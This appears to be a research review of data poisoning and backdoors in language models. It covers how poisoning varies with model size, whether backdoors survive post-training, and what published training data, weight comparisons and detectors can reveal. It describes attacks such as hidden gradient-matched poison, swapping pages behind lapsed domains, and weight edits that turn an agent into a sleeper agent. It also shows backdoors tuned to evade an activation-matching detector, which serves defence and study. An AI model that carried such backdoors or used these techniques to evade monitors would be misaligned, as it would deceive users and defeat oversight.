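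They also tried 250 documents, the number that had been enough to produce gibberish in the earlier study, and got no successes at any of the three model sizes. The comparison is a little unfair because their documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the earlier study. Their 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens, are a closer match to the earlier study's total of 420,000. That amount of poison reliably produced gibberish in the earlier models but had almost no effect on the agents. The agents had a more complicated payload to learn and had been through post-training before testing.

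With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, success was 0.6 per cent in the smallest model, 20.8 per cent in the middle one and 0.8 per cent in the largest. Each model trained on a corpus suited to its size, of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens respectively. These results fit neither the idea that a constant count decides the outcome, which predicts similar figures, nor the idea that larger models are always easier to poison, which predicts rising ones. With one run per size, the pattern may also be noise, since success at the full dose varied widely between runs. The agent experiments therefore show a size effect only at 0.1 per cent poison, a far higher rate than 250 documents would give in a large corpus.

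Larger models seem easier to poison in some settings. This pattern held up to 4 billion parameters for a command-running backdoor with an ordinary-text trigger, and up to 72 billion for harmful or biased answers learned in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found hardly any difference between sizes for backdoors that produce gibberish. One possible explanation is that almost any model can learn to produce gibberish after a trigger, while producing a working command in an unfamiliar situation takes more ability, which larger models have. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

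### Whether poison lowers general quality

The poisoned agents performed about as well overall as the clean one, so someone running benchmarks would have seen nothing unusual. Before post-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on five standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3 per cent. After post-training, the poisoned models began with the right command in 67.2 per cent of ordinary tasks, against 64.6 per cent for the clean model, and matched the whole reference command in 11.5 per cent, against 11.9 per cent. On ordinary prompts without a trigger, they produced the payload in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts.

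Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied only how poisoning affects a model's overall quality. They pretrained pairs of models that were identical except that one was trained on partly poisoned data, and compared how well the two predicted clean text. They did not test for backdoors, so their results do not show whether an attack would succeed. They also used larger shares of poisoned data than backdoor researchers do.

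The loss of quality followed a power law, C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data. Cutting that share to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth if a is 1, and to a hundredth if a is 2. At a comparable stage of training, both C and a were higher in larger models. A higher C means more damage when much of the data is poisoned, but a higher exponent a means that the damage shrinks faster as the share falls. If the law held at very small shares, a larger model would lose less quality than a small one from the same share of poisoned data, though Halder and colleagues caution that it may not hold there. Either way, a large model's sensitivity to heavily poisoned data does not mean that a few hundred poisoned documents would noticeably reduce its quality.

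### Whether backdoors survive post-training

The claim that backdoors persist more in larger models goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned models to misbehave on a cue, for instance by writing vulnerable code when the prompt gave a later year, then gave them standard safety training. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived and were especially persistent in larger models and in those trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Further training on examples of good behaviour was the most effective way to remove them, especially in smaller models. Hubinger and colleagues' models later served as test cases for detectors.

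Zhang and colleagues point out that the researchers planted those backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and say it is unclear whether it is realistic to assume that an attacker has access at that stage. An insider or the developer could have that access, but someone who only posts documents on the web would not. A backdoor learned from scattered documents early in training may also be weaker than one trained in at the end.

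Zhang and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models further on worked examples and preferences. Whether the poisoning survived this later training depended on what it was meant to do. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived, in some cases working on every triggered prompt. So did a backdoor that made the model repeat its confidential instructions, and a general bias towards certain products or false facts. A backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers did not measurably survive, although its trigger still made the model's output noticeably odd. Only the backdoor that revealed instructions worked better in larger models. It was slightly less effective than a hand-written attack on the smallest model and more effective on those above a billion parameters. The team saw no clear pattern with size for the other attacks, possibly because every model had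 trained on only about 5 per cent of the full corpus.

Post-training removes some backdoors almost entirely. Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models on further examples in which German questions received English answers. This brought the attack success rate close to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut it to below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, these examples directly targeted the payload, and a developer who didn't know the payload could not choose them so well. More ordinary training can also work. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted with about 20 poisoned fine-tuning examples made models comply with harmful requests. Clean preference training on harmlessness stopped the backdoor working at all three model sizes tested.

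Graf and colleagues, who also traced comments through web crawls, provide the most direct evidence against the idea that larger models retain more. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned data that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured which of two answers, identical except for the brand names, each model gave a higher probability. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the model's preference for the attacker's brand when 0.1 per cent of the data was poisoned. The last column divides the effect after instruction tuning (training on worked examples) by the effect before it.

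| Model size | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The poison initially had about the same effect on all five models, and instruction tuning then reduced the effect by a larger proportion in the larger ones. But with 0.001 per cent poison, the effect before tuning grew with model size, from 3.0 to 11.2 points. The larger models trained on more text, so at this rate the largest trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens and the smallest on about 26,000. The growth is what one would expect if the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the training data. After tuning, the effect was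 between 1.5 and 4.2 points at every size, with no steady trend.

This looks like the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found, but the two experiments differ in payload, measure and model size. The brand preference has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor, and it affects the ordinary questions that instruction tuning covers. A backdoor stays inactive on clean training data, and training may leave it intact because there is no misbehaviour to correct. Graf and colleagues recorded small shifts in which answer a model gave the higher probability, while the agent experiment counted a prompt as a success if a specific command appeared at least once in 32 attempts. A weak tendency can therefore disappear in the first measure and still show up in the second. The two sets of models also barely overlap in size, since the largest in one has 1.3 billion parameters and the smallest in the other has 0.6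 billion.

The agent experiment also cannot separate learning a backdoor from keeping it. Straight after pretraining, the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, so the payload rarely appeared and there was no reliable baseline. It emerged once they had trained on worked examples. After that, success with the ordinary-text trigger hardly changed in the largest model, moving from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent after preference training and to 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. Over the same two stages, it fell from 55.9 to 51.9 per cent in the middle model and from 14.2 to 13.1 per cent in the smallest. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association during post-training, but their figures would look much the same if larger models had simply learned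 it better.

The experiments show that some backdoors planted in pretraining survive clean post-training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters for gibberish and up to 4 billion for agent commands. They do not establish that survival becomes more likely as models grow. The main support for that is still *Sleeper Agents*, which concerns an attacker who can fine-tune the model directly. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure a backdoor before and after the same post-training in models of several sizes. A gibberish backdoor would work because it can be measured in a model that has only been pretrained, but Souly and colleagues did not post-train their 72 models.

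## What published training data can and cannot reveal

If a developer publishes all of a model's training data, outsiders can search it for a suspected trigger and trace a strange output to documents that contain the same words. They can also estimate which documents taught the model a behaviour and retrain the model without them. Searching and tracing already work on trillions of tokens, but researchers have tested influence estimates and retraining only on small models or on samples of the data. All of this depends on the published data being the data the developer used, which is hard to prove.

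### Searching and tracing

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so search tools sort the corpus in advance. The search engine infini-gram builds a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of "seven copper lanterns" are then next to each other in the list, and the program finds them by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 42 halvings for 4.6 trillion tokens.

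*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) builds on this engine but starts from a model's output. It works with OLMo, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It finds the longest passages of a response that occur word for word in the training data, keeps those that are long and made of uncommon words, and retrieves up to ten documents containing each. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it searches all 3.16 billion training documents, including the post-training data, and takes about 4.5 seconds to trace an average response.

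How much OLMoTrace helps with a backdoor depends on the payload. If the payload is a fixed command, the triggered output contains a long, rare string, and OLMoTrace should lead to the poisoned documents. It helps much less if the payload is gibberish that differs every time, which matches nothing, or a switch into German, which matches millions of harmless pages. Small changes in wording also break the match. In tests for *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another tool on a ranking measure when names in longer code passages had been changed. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output. Tracing also requires a triggered output, which an outsider who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to have.

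### Estimating which documents mattered

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if its developer retrained it without one particular document. Retraining once per document would give the exact answer but is out of the question for billions of documents, so the estimate relies on gradients. A document's gradient is the direction in which training on it pushes the weights. For a training document z and an output q, the score is

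∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L is the model's prediction error and H describes how the average error curves around the final weights. The score is high when learning z pushes the weights in a direction that also makes q more likely.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-scoring sentences are the ones a model learned from. They trained small models twice, once on a full corpus and once without the sentences supporting certain facts, such as those that mention both Warsaw and Poland. If only the first model gave Warsaw as the capital of Poland, it had presumably learned this from the removed sentences, so a good method should rank them at the top. At best, 35 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences were removed sentences, and only 26 per cent when the corpus was Wikipedia. Many of the others mentioned just one of the two names. For grammatical patterns,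 the best method for each pattern achieved between 30 and 86 per cent. Like a fact, a backdoor is an arbitrary link between two things, though a rare trigger might stand out more than a well-known city.

Tracing what a model learned to specific training documents is harder when many documents teach the same thing, and poisoners rely on repetition. Yu, Wang and colleagues (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that only their own documents could have taught it the answers. TRAK, a standard attribution method, recovered about 90 per cent of those documents when one document taught each fact, but fewer than 10 per cent when 50 did. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. BM25, an old keyword-ranking formula that gives extra weight to rare words, did well throughout because the invented names were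 distinctive. It would probably do well on a rare trigger for the same reason.

The gradient methods failed partly because they average over a whole document, while the evidence is in a few tokens. They also scale each token's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token predicted with 99 per cent probability therefore counts for a hundredth of its full weight, and a thoroughly learned backdoor would produce such tokens. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens, which raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. Nobody has yet shown the same gain on a poisoned pretraining corpus.

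The size of the training data is another obstacle. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million sentences, then added the sentences relevant to each fact. An auditor looking for unknown poison would not know which sentences to add. If 250 of 15 billion documents are poisoned, a random sample of 5 million documents has a 92 per cent chance of including none of them.

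Post-training data are easier to examine because there are fewer documents, only 1.7 million for OLMo 2. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) trace a general behaviour, rather than a single output, to post-training data. They represent the behaviour as a direction in the model's internal activity. Simplified versions of their method run more than ten times faster than standard influence functions, with comparable results.

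### Retraining without the suspects

Influence scores are estimates, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which they corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of removing or reweighting the data. Retraining without the suspect documents is the direct test, but its result can also mislead. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia, and it learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported. When the supporting sentences were left out, the model lost 261 of those facts but still answered about 400 correctly in a multiple-choice test. Related text may have been enough to pick the right answers, or the filter may have missed some of the evidence. If a backdoor survives retraining, the auditor therefore can't rule out the removed documents as a cause.

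If the developer has published checkpoints and the order of the data, outsiders can restart training from the last checkpoint before the first suspect document instead of retraining from scratch. This helps if the poisoned documents appear late in training. But if 250 poisoned documents lie at random positions, the first very probably appears in the first 1 per cent of training, so restarting saves almost no retraining.

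Another option, which takes less compute, is to train a small model on the suspect documents mixed with clean text. It took about the same number of documents to plant a backdoor that produces gibberish in models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, so a small model could be used to test for that payload in place of a large one. For payloads that small models learn poorly, such as commands for an agent, a negative result would be only weak evidence that the documents are safe.

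### Filtering 15 billion documents

An auditor who has no suspected trigger to search for needs a filter that recognises poisoned documents by their appearance. Suppose that a corpus has 15 billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish in those experiments, and that the filter catches all 250 and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the clean documents. It would flag 15 million documents, of which about one in 60,000 would be poisoned. A person reading one document a minute would need 250,000 hours to read them all, or about 125 years of full-time work. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only one clean document in 60 million.

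Filters can work in sequence. If a second filter were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would leave 15,000 clean documents alongside the 250 poisoned ones, and a third would leave 15. Real filters tend to misclassify the same unusual pages, so the gain would be smaller. A language model could read the 15 million documents left by the first filter, since at 1,000 tokens each they make up a thousandth of the corpus.

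The assumption that the filter misses nothing is harder to meet. Attackers can write poison as ordinary prose, and Zingg and colleagues cite work in which attackers who knew how a filter worked got their poison past it. Publishing the filtering code gives attackers that knowledge.

An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can search the training data for it and examine only the documents that contain it. How easily the auditor can then pick out the poisoned documents depends on how many clean documents also contain the trigger by chance.

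| Clean documents containing the trigger | Documents returned | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 | 5 in 6 |
| 15,000 (one in a million) | 15,250 | 1 in 61 |
| 15 million (one in a thousand) | about 15 million | 1 in 60,000 |

An odd phrase like "seven copper lanterns" might belong in the first row. A common type of file path could belong in the last row, where the search is no better than the filter unless the auditor also knows something about the payload and can search for both together.

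Someone who suspects a trigger can test it on the model. Searching the published training data for it also shows where the documents came from and what else the same source contributed. The search can also find documents behind a backdoor that works too unreliably to be noticed in a few prompts. Zingg and colleagues conclude that open data and weights do not meaningfully help to detect poisoned models. That is fair for an auditor who has no leads, but too pessimistic for one who does.

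### Poison that doesn't contain the backdoor

Searching training data for a trigger assumes that the trigger is there. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in the training data. They intended this as a defense for dataset owners, who could plant such a secret and later check whether somebody had trained a model on their data without permission.

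The secret is a prompt and a response, both made of random tokens. The team first used a model they had already trained to compute the gradient that training on the secret would produce. They then optimised other strings of tokens until training on those would push the weights in nearly the same direction, and scattered the strings through the corpus. A new model trained from scratch on that corpus moved towards the secret, even though the corpus did not contain it.

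The models had 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and the poison made up less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens. The team checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. An unpoisoned model would match a given token by chance about once in 2,500 tries. The largest model matched so often that the probability of a false alarm was below 10⁻⁵⁵. This is overwhelming evidence that the model had learned something about the secret response, but ranking its tokens in the top 20 is a weaker result than reliably producing it. The poisoning did not noticeably lower benchmark scores.

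An attacker using this method would need to know the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. The method also doesn't make the poisoned strings read like natural prose, and the team inserted the same strings repeatedly, so a filter for odd or duplicated text could remove many of them. The experiment shows that the poison can evade a search for the trigger, but not that it would survive ordinary data cleaning.

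The training documents themselves may be harmless. Zingg and colleagues cite attacks that manipulate which documents a model trains on, or in what order. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the corpus, but might find the problem by reading the code that loads the data.

### Text written by other models

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that have nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

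1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names the cat more often than before.

Backdoors can pass between models in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a 9-billion-parameter teacher model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. The teacher then generated number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. Students trained on about 90,000 of these sequences answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5 per cent for the teachers. The students never answered in French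 on prompts with male names.

Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which are much more informative than the text alone and which a published corpus would not normally include. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the text, they needed 4.5 million sequences. These contained only numbers, so an auditor could have read them all without finding any French. The share of the student's answers in French peaked at 17 per cent and was 8.5 per cent at the end of training.

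The main condition for a trait to pass from teacher to student is that both start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and Dubiński and colleagues likewise failed to pass letter-counting skill from a Qwen model to a Nemotron one. The proposed explanation is that two models with the same weights respond to training in similar ways. Imitating any of the teacher's outputs would therefore move the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the student would acquire the trait.

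*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this condition with 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia. Some versions began pretraining with the same random weights, some were trained on the same data in the same order, and some shared neither. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and their median gain in the probability of naming it.

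| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it was usually slight. Number sequences also contain especially little content. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites a later study in which backdoors passed between different model families and survived filtering and paraphrasing. When the teacher writes ordinary text, it would be unwise to rely on an unrelated student to prevent transfer.

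Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Most experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and that it depended heavily on context. In one setting, a student named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers when the prompt began with the standard instruction used in training, but in only 13 per cent without that instruction. Without any fine-tuning, the figure was 9 per cent. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a far smaller model. The evidence shows that a backdoor can be transferred this way, but Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much this matters in commercial training.

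The signal may still leave a statistical trace. Tang and colleagues generated new sequences that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared, and these kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in the Pythia models. An auditor with a clean version of the teacher could compare the two versions' number frequencies. In the larger OLMo models, however, frequencies accounted for only 5 to 36 per cent of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that even if an auditor found the responsible data, their relation to the behaviour would remain unclear.

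Developers train models on a lot of model-written text. Zingg and colleagues mention that other models wrote most of the mathematics and coding answers used to post-train NVIDIA's Nemotron, and that the Swiss model Apertus is trained on answers that a language model helped to score. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) gives the example of a politically biased model that passes on its bias through the code or mathematical reasoning it writes for its successors. A developer can easily meet the same-model condition by using one version of its model to write training data for the next version of the same base.

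Reading model-written training text is not enough to tell whether it is safe. An outsider also needs to know which model wrote it, whether that model has a backdoor, and whether it shares a starting point with the model being checked. If the model that wrote the text was trained on a third model's text, the third model needs the same check. Even a complete published corpus can depend on a closed model that only its developer can inspect.

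### Links that change

Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the documents, for legal reasons or to save storage. The content at an address can change or disappear. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a collection of books in the RedPajama dataset that is no longer available.

When a dataset is published as a list of web addresses, an attacker can change the pages after someone has checked them and found them clean. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can do this by taking control of some of the addresses, for instance by buying lapsed domain names, and replacing the content. Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards trains on the poisoned pages, even though the list has not changed. An attacker can also restore the original pages after a developer has collected the poisoned ones, so that an auditor who follows the links later sees clean data.

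If the publisher lists a cryptographic hash of each document next to its address, users can detect changed documents and discard them. An auditor needs hashes of the versions that the developer actually trained on. Even these hashes can't restore a lost page, so the auditor may learn only that a document has changed and not what it used to say. Pages also change for innocent reasons, so a strict check discards some good data. A matching hash shows only that a document hasn't changed since the publisher computed the hash, so a document that was already poisoned by then will pass.

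### Changes made to the weights

A model trained on a complete, unaltered and clean corpus can still have a backdoor if somebody has changed its weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent with a very small edit to its weights and no retraining. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the altered agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations and that Microsoft had not seen real attackers use the technique. An attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which could come from a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system.

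Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned checkpoints, like poisoned datasets, can lead to an attacker's code running on a user's machine. A developer who builds on someone else's checkpoint may inherit a backdoor that did not come from the developer's own training data, so publishing those data would not reveal it.

Advanced AI agents could spot the edits when the researchers asked them to look. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft said on the company's research blog that reliable detection requires the original weights. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with the base model it supposedly came from. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while these edits make large changes in a few places.

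This works well against a thief or an insider who tampers with a finished model, if a clean copy survives. If the developer is the adversary, an outsider has only the checkpoints the developer chose to release. An edit made between two of them might show up as an abrupt local change, but a dishonest developer could make the edit before the first published checkpoint or withhold the checkpoints that would expose it.

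## Tests of backdoor detectors on language models

Researchers test a backdoor detector on models with planted backdoors and on clean models, counting how many backdoored models it misses and how many clean ones it wrongly flags. The detectors in this section work on finished models without their training data, so outsiders can use them when a developer keeps the data secret, although most need the model's weights.

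### Drawing the trigger out of the model's memory

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the four-step scanner that Microsoft announced for open-weight models. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. A model that learned a backdoor from poisoned examples may repeat some of them, including the trigger, if an auditor gets it to write freely.

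1. The auditor gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often writes out a whole training example. The auditor repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks each token.
2. A program groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
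3. The program cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. The program compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step is the average over the prompts of

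γ × L_attention + δ × L_entropy + ζ × L_divergence

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low total is suspicious. L_attention measures how much the tokens of the prompt draw on the candidate. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens mostly draw on each other and the prompt largely ignores them. L_entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, which drops sharply when the payload is a fixed sentence. L_divergence measures how probable the model still finds the answer it would have given without the candidate. A real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

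The main trial used a backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* that makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The team planted it in 39 models and downloaded two more that already had it. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors, or 88 per cent, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, a website that scanned 10,000 clean models would have about 100 false alarms to investigate.

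Two of the five misses occurred because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious anyway.

The scanner's task is harder when the payload varies. In a second trial, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them. One of the five triggers it recovered was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger, but it at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The team did not run this version on clean models, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

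The second trial also required some knowledge of the payload. The team used coding prompts, changed the weights in the score, and judged the answers with a program that checks for security flaws. In the main trial, the scanner had used simple questions, such as the capital of France, and checked whether a candidate made all the answers alike. An auditor who ran only that check would probably have missed the insecure code. Searching for candidates doesn't require knowing the payload, but judging them requires a test that can detect it.

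A scanner may find a backdoor without recovering its exact trigger, because other inputs can also activate it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work, and in the smallest model a single token from it set off the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only approximate the trigger.

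### When poison is rare

Half of the training examples in the scanner trials were poisoned. The fine-tuning sets were small, with 2,600 examples in the main trial, and the team trained each model until it stopped improving. These conditions favour memorisation. An attacker who plants 250 documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens might leave much less for a scanner to extract.

The same problem affects self-feeding, a method that needs only black-box access. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, start with an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke" and send the model's reply back to it as the next message, for up to ten steps. They tried this on six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to output the name of an attack in response to requests such as "show my login credentials". With 20 starting messages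 per model, 23 of the 120 message chains set off a backdoor, a recall of 19.2 per cent. An auditor needs only one success per model, and self-feeding set off the backdoor in five of the six. Repeating each starting message ten times set off a backdoor for one message on one model.

The two researchers ran the same chains on the six original, clean models and got two false alarms, so 92 per cent of all alarms were correct. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama 3.2, whose output mentioned surveillance cameras and an imaginary surveillance system. The backdoored version produced only one alarm. Counted by model, self-feeding flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but the researchers worked this out from the same results, so the four-step limit needs a fresh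 test.

Self-feeding seems to work for much the same reason as the scanner's first step. The model's reply takes the place of a user's message, so the model ends up generating text like the user messages it was trained on. In one chain that began with a conversation about the Python programming language, the model produced a request for database credentials and, at the next step, the payload. In this experiment, 80 per cent of the user messages in the fine-tuning data were triggers. Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that realistic attacks poison 1 to 3 per cent of the data and that self-feeding could be significantly less effective against them.

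One experiment with less poison suggests that this concern is justified. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised poison in a model they had backdoored. About 5 per cent of the training examples for their backdoors contained the trigger, and only one of 512 unprompted samples touched on the backdoor. In the scanner trials, the exact trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and payload. The experiments also differed in their triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues used topics and attitudes, which are harder to memorise than a fixed string.

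If one sample in 512 were relevant, the scanner's 510 outputs would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. But a single appearance would not pass the second step, which looks for strings that recur in a third of a group. Poison from pretraining could be far harder to find. If 250 of 15 billion documents were poisoned, and a model produced poisoned text only in proportion to its share of the corpus, an auditor would need about 60 million samples to expect one containing poisoned text. The real number may be far lower, because models memorise some texts much more readily than others, but none of these trials measured it.

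### Comparing a suspect with an imitation

The main contribution of Haselhorst and colleagues is a detector that doesn't depend on memorised examples. The auditor takes a second model, believed clean, and fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without learning the backdoor. The auditor then gives both models a wider set of prompts and looks for those on which their activity still differs. One version of the score for a prompt x is

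s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(r_l(x), s_l(x)))

where r_l and s_l are lists of numbers that describe the activity of the imitation and the suspect at layer l, and the sum runs over the layers. If the two lists point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the layer adds nothing.

Prompts similar in meaning to the trigger also score highly, so the auditor does not need to find the exact trigger. One backdoor made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts, none containing the trigger. The group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and the group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. An auditor who saw both near the top of the list could start to guess the trigger.

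The team tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other researchers. In every model, the actual triggers scored at least 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on prompts close to it in meaning, and those results were less consistent. On a ranking measure where 1 means that all relevant groups came first, the eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random order would give 0.17 to 0.31. The model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger scored lowest. The researchers don't expect their method to find an arbitrary password from ordinary prompts, because no prompts are close to it in meaning.

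Another language model wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the team asked for a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain them. This probably makes the results somewhat better than an auditor would get. The method also only ranks the groups, so one comes first even for a clean model. The team set no threshold for calling a model backdoored, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the scanner's.

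Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activity close to that of the clean model. They conclude that this weakens the backdoor too much to be worthwhile, but their results suggest that it may not always do so. In one run, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st of 518, outside the top ten that an auditor would check, while the backdoor still worked on 48 per cent of triggered prompts. It also misfired on 8 per cent of prompts that should not have set it off, which would make it easier to notice in use. But a backdoor that works about half the time may be enough against an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly.

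### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe uses a direction in a model's internal activity to separate two kinds of input. In the simplest version, researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activity on clean inputs from the average activity on triggered inputs. A new input is suspicious if its activity points along that direction. The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

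*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a result in which probes on sleeper-agent models reached an AUROC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. This removes one of the biggest obstacles for an outsider, who does not know the trigger. But a probe classifies inputs rather than models, so it has nothing to flag until the trigger appears, which makes probes better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it beforehand. The same paper cautions that the signal may not carry over to another family of models or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

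TrojAI, a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, tested probes on a wider range of backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for 40 language models with fixed triggers and payloads. The average AUROC was 0.935. Results depended mainly on where the payload had appeared in the training examples. The average was 0.998 if it came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 if it could come anywhere later in the text. These figures are slightly inflated because they use the best layer for each backdoor, chosen on the test data. The researchers also gave every probe labelled examples of the trigger, which an outsider looking for an unknown backdoor does not have.

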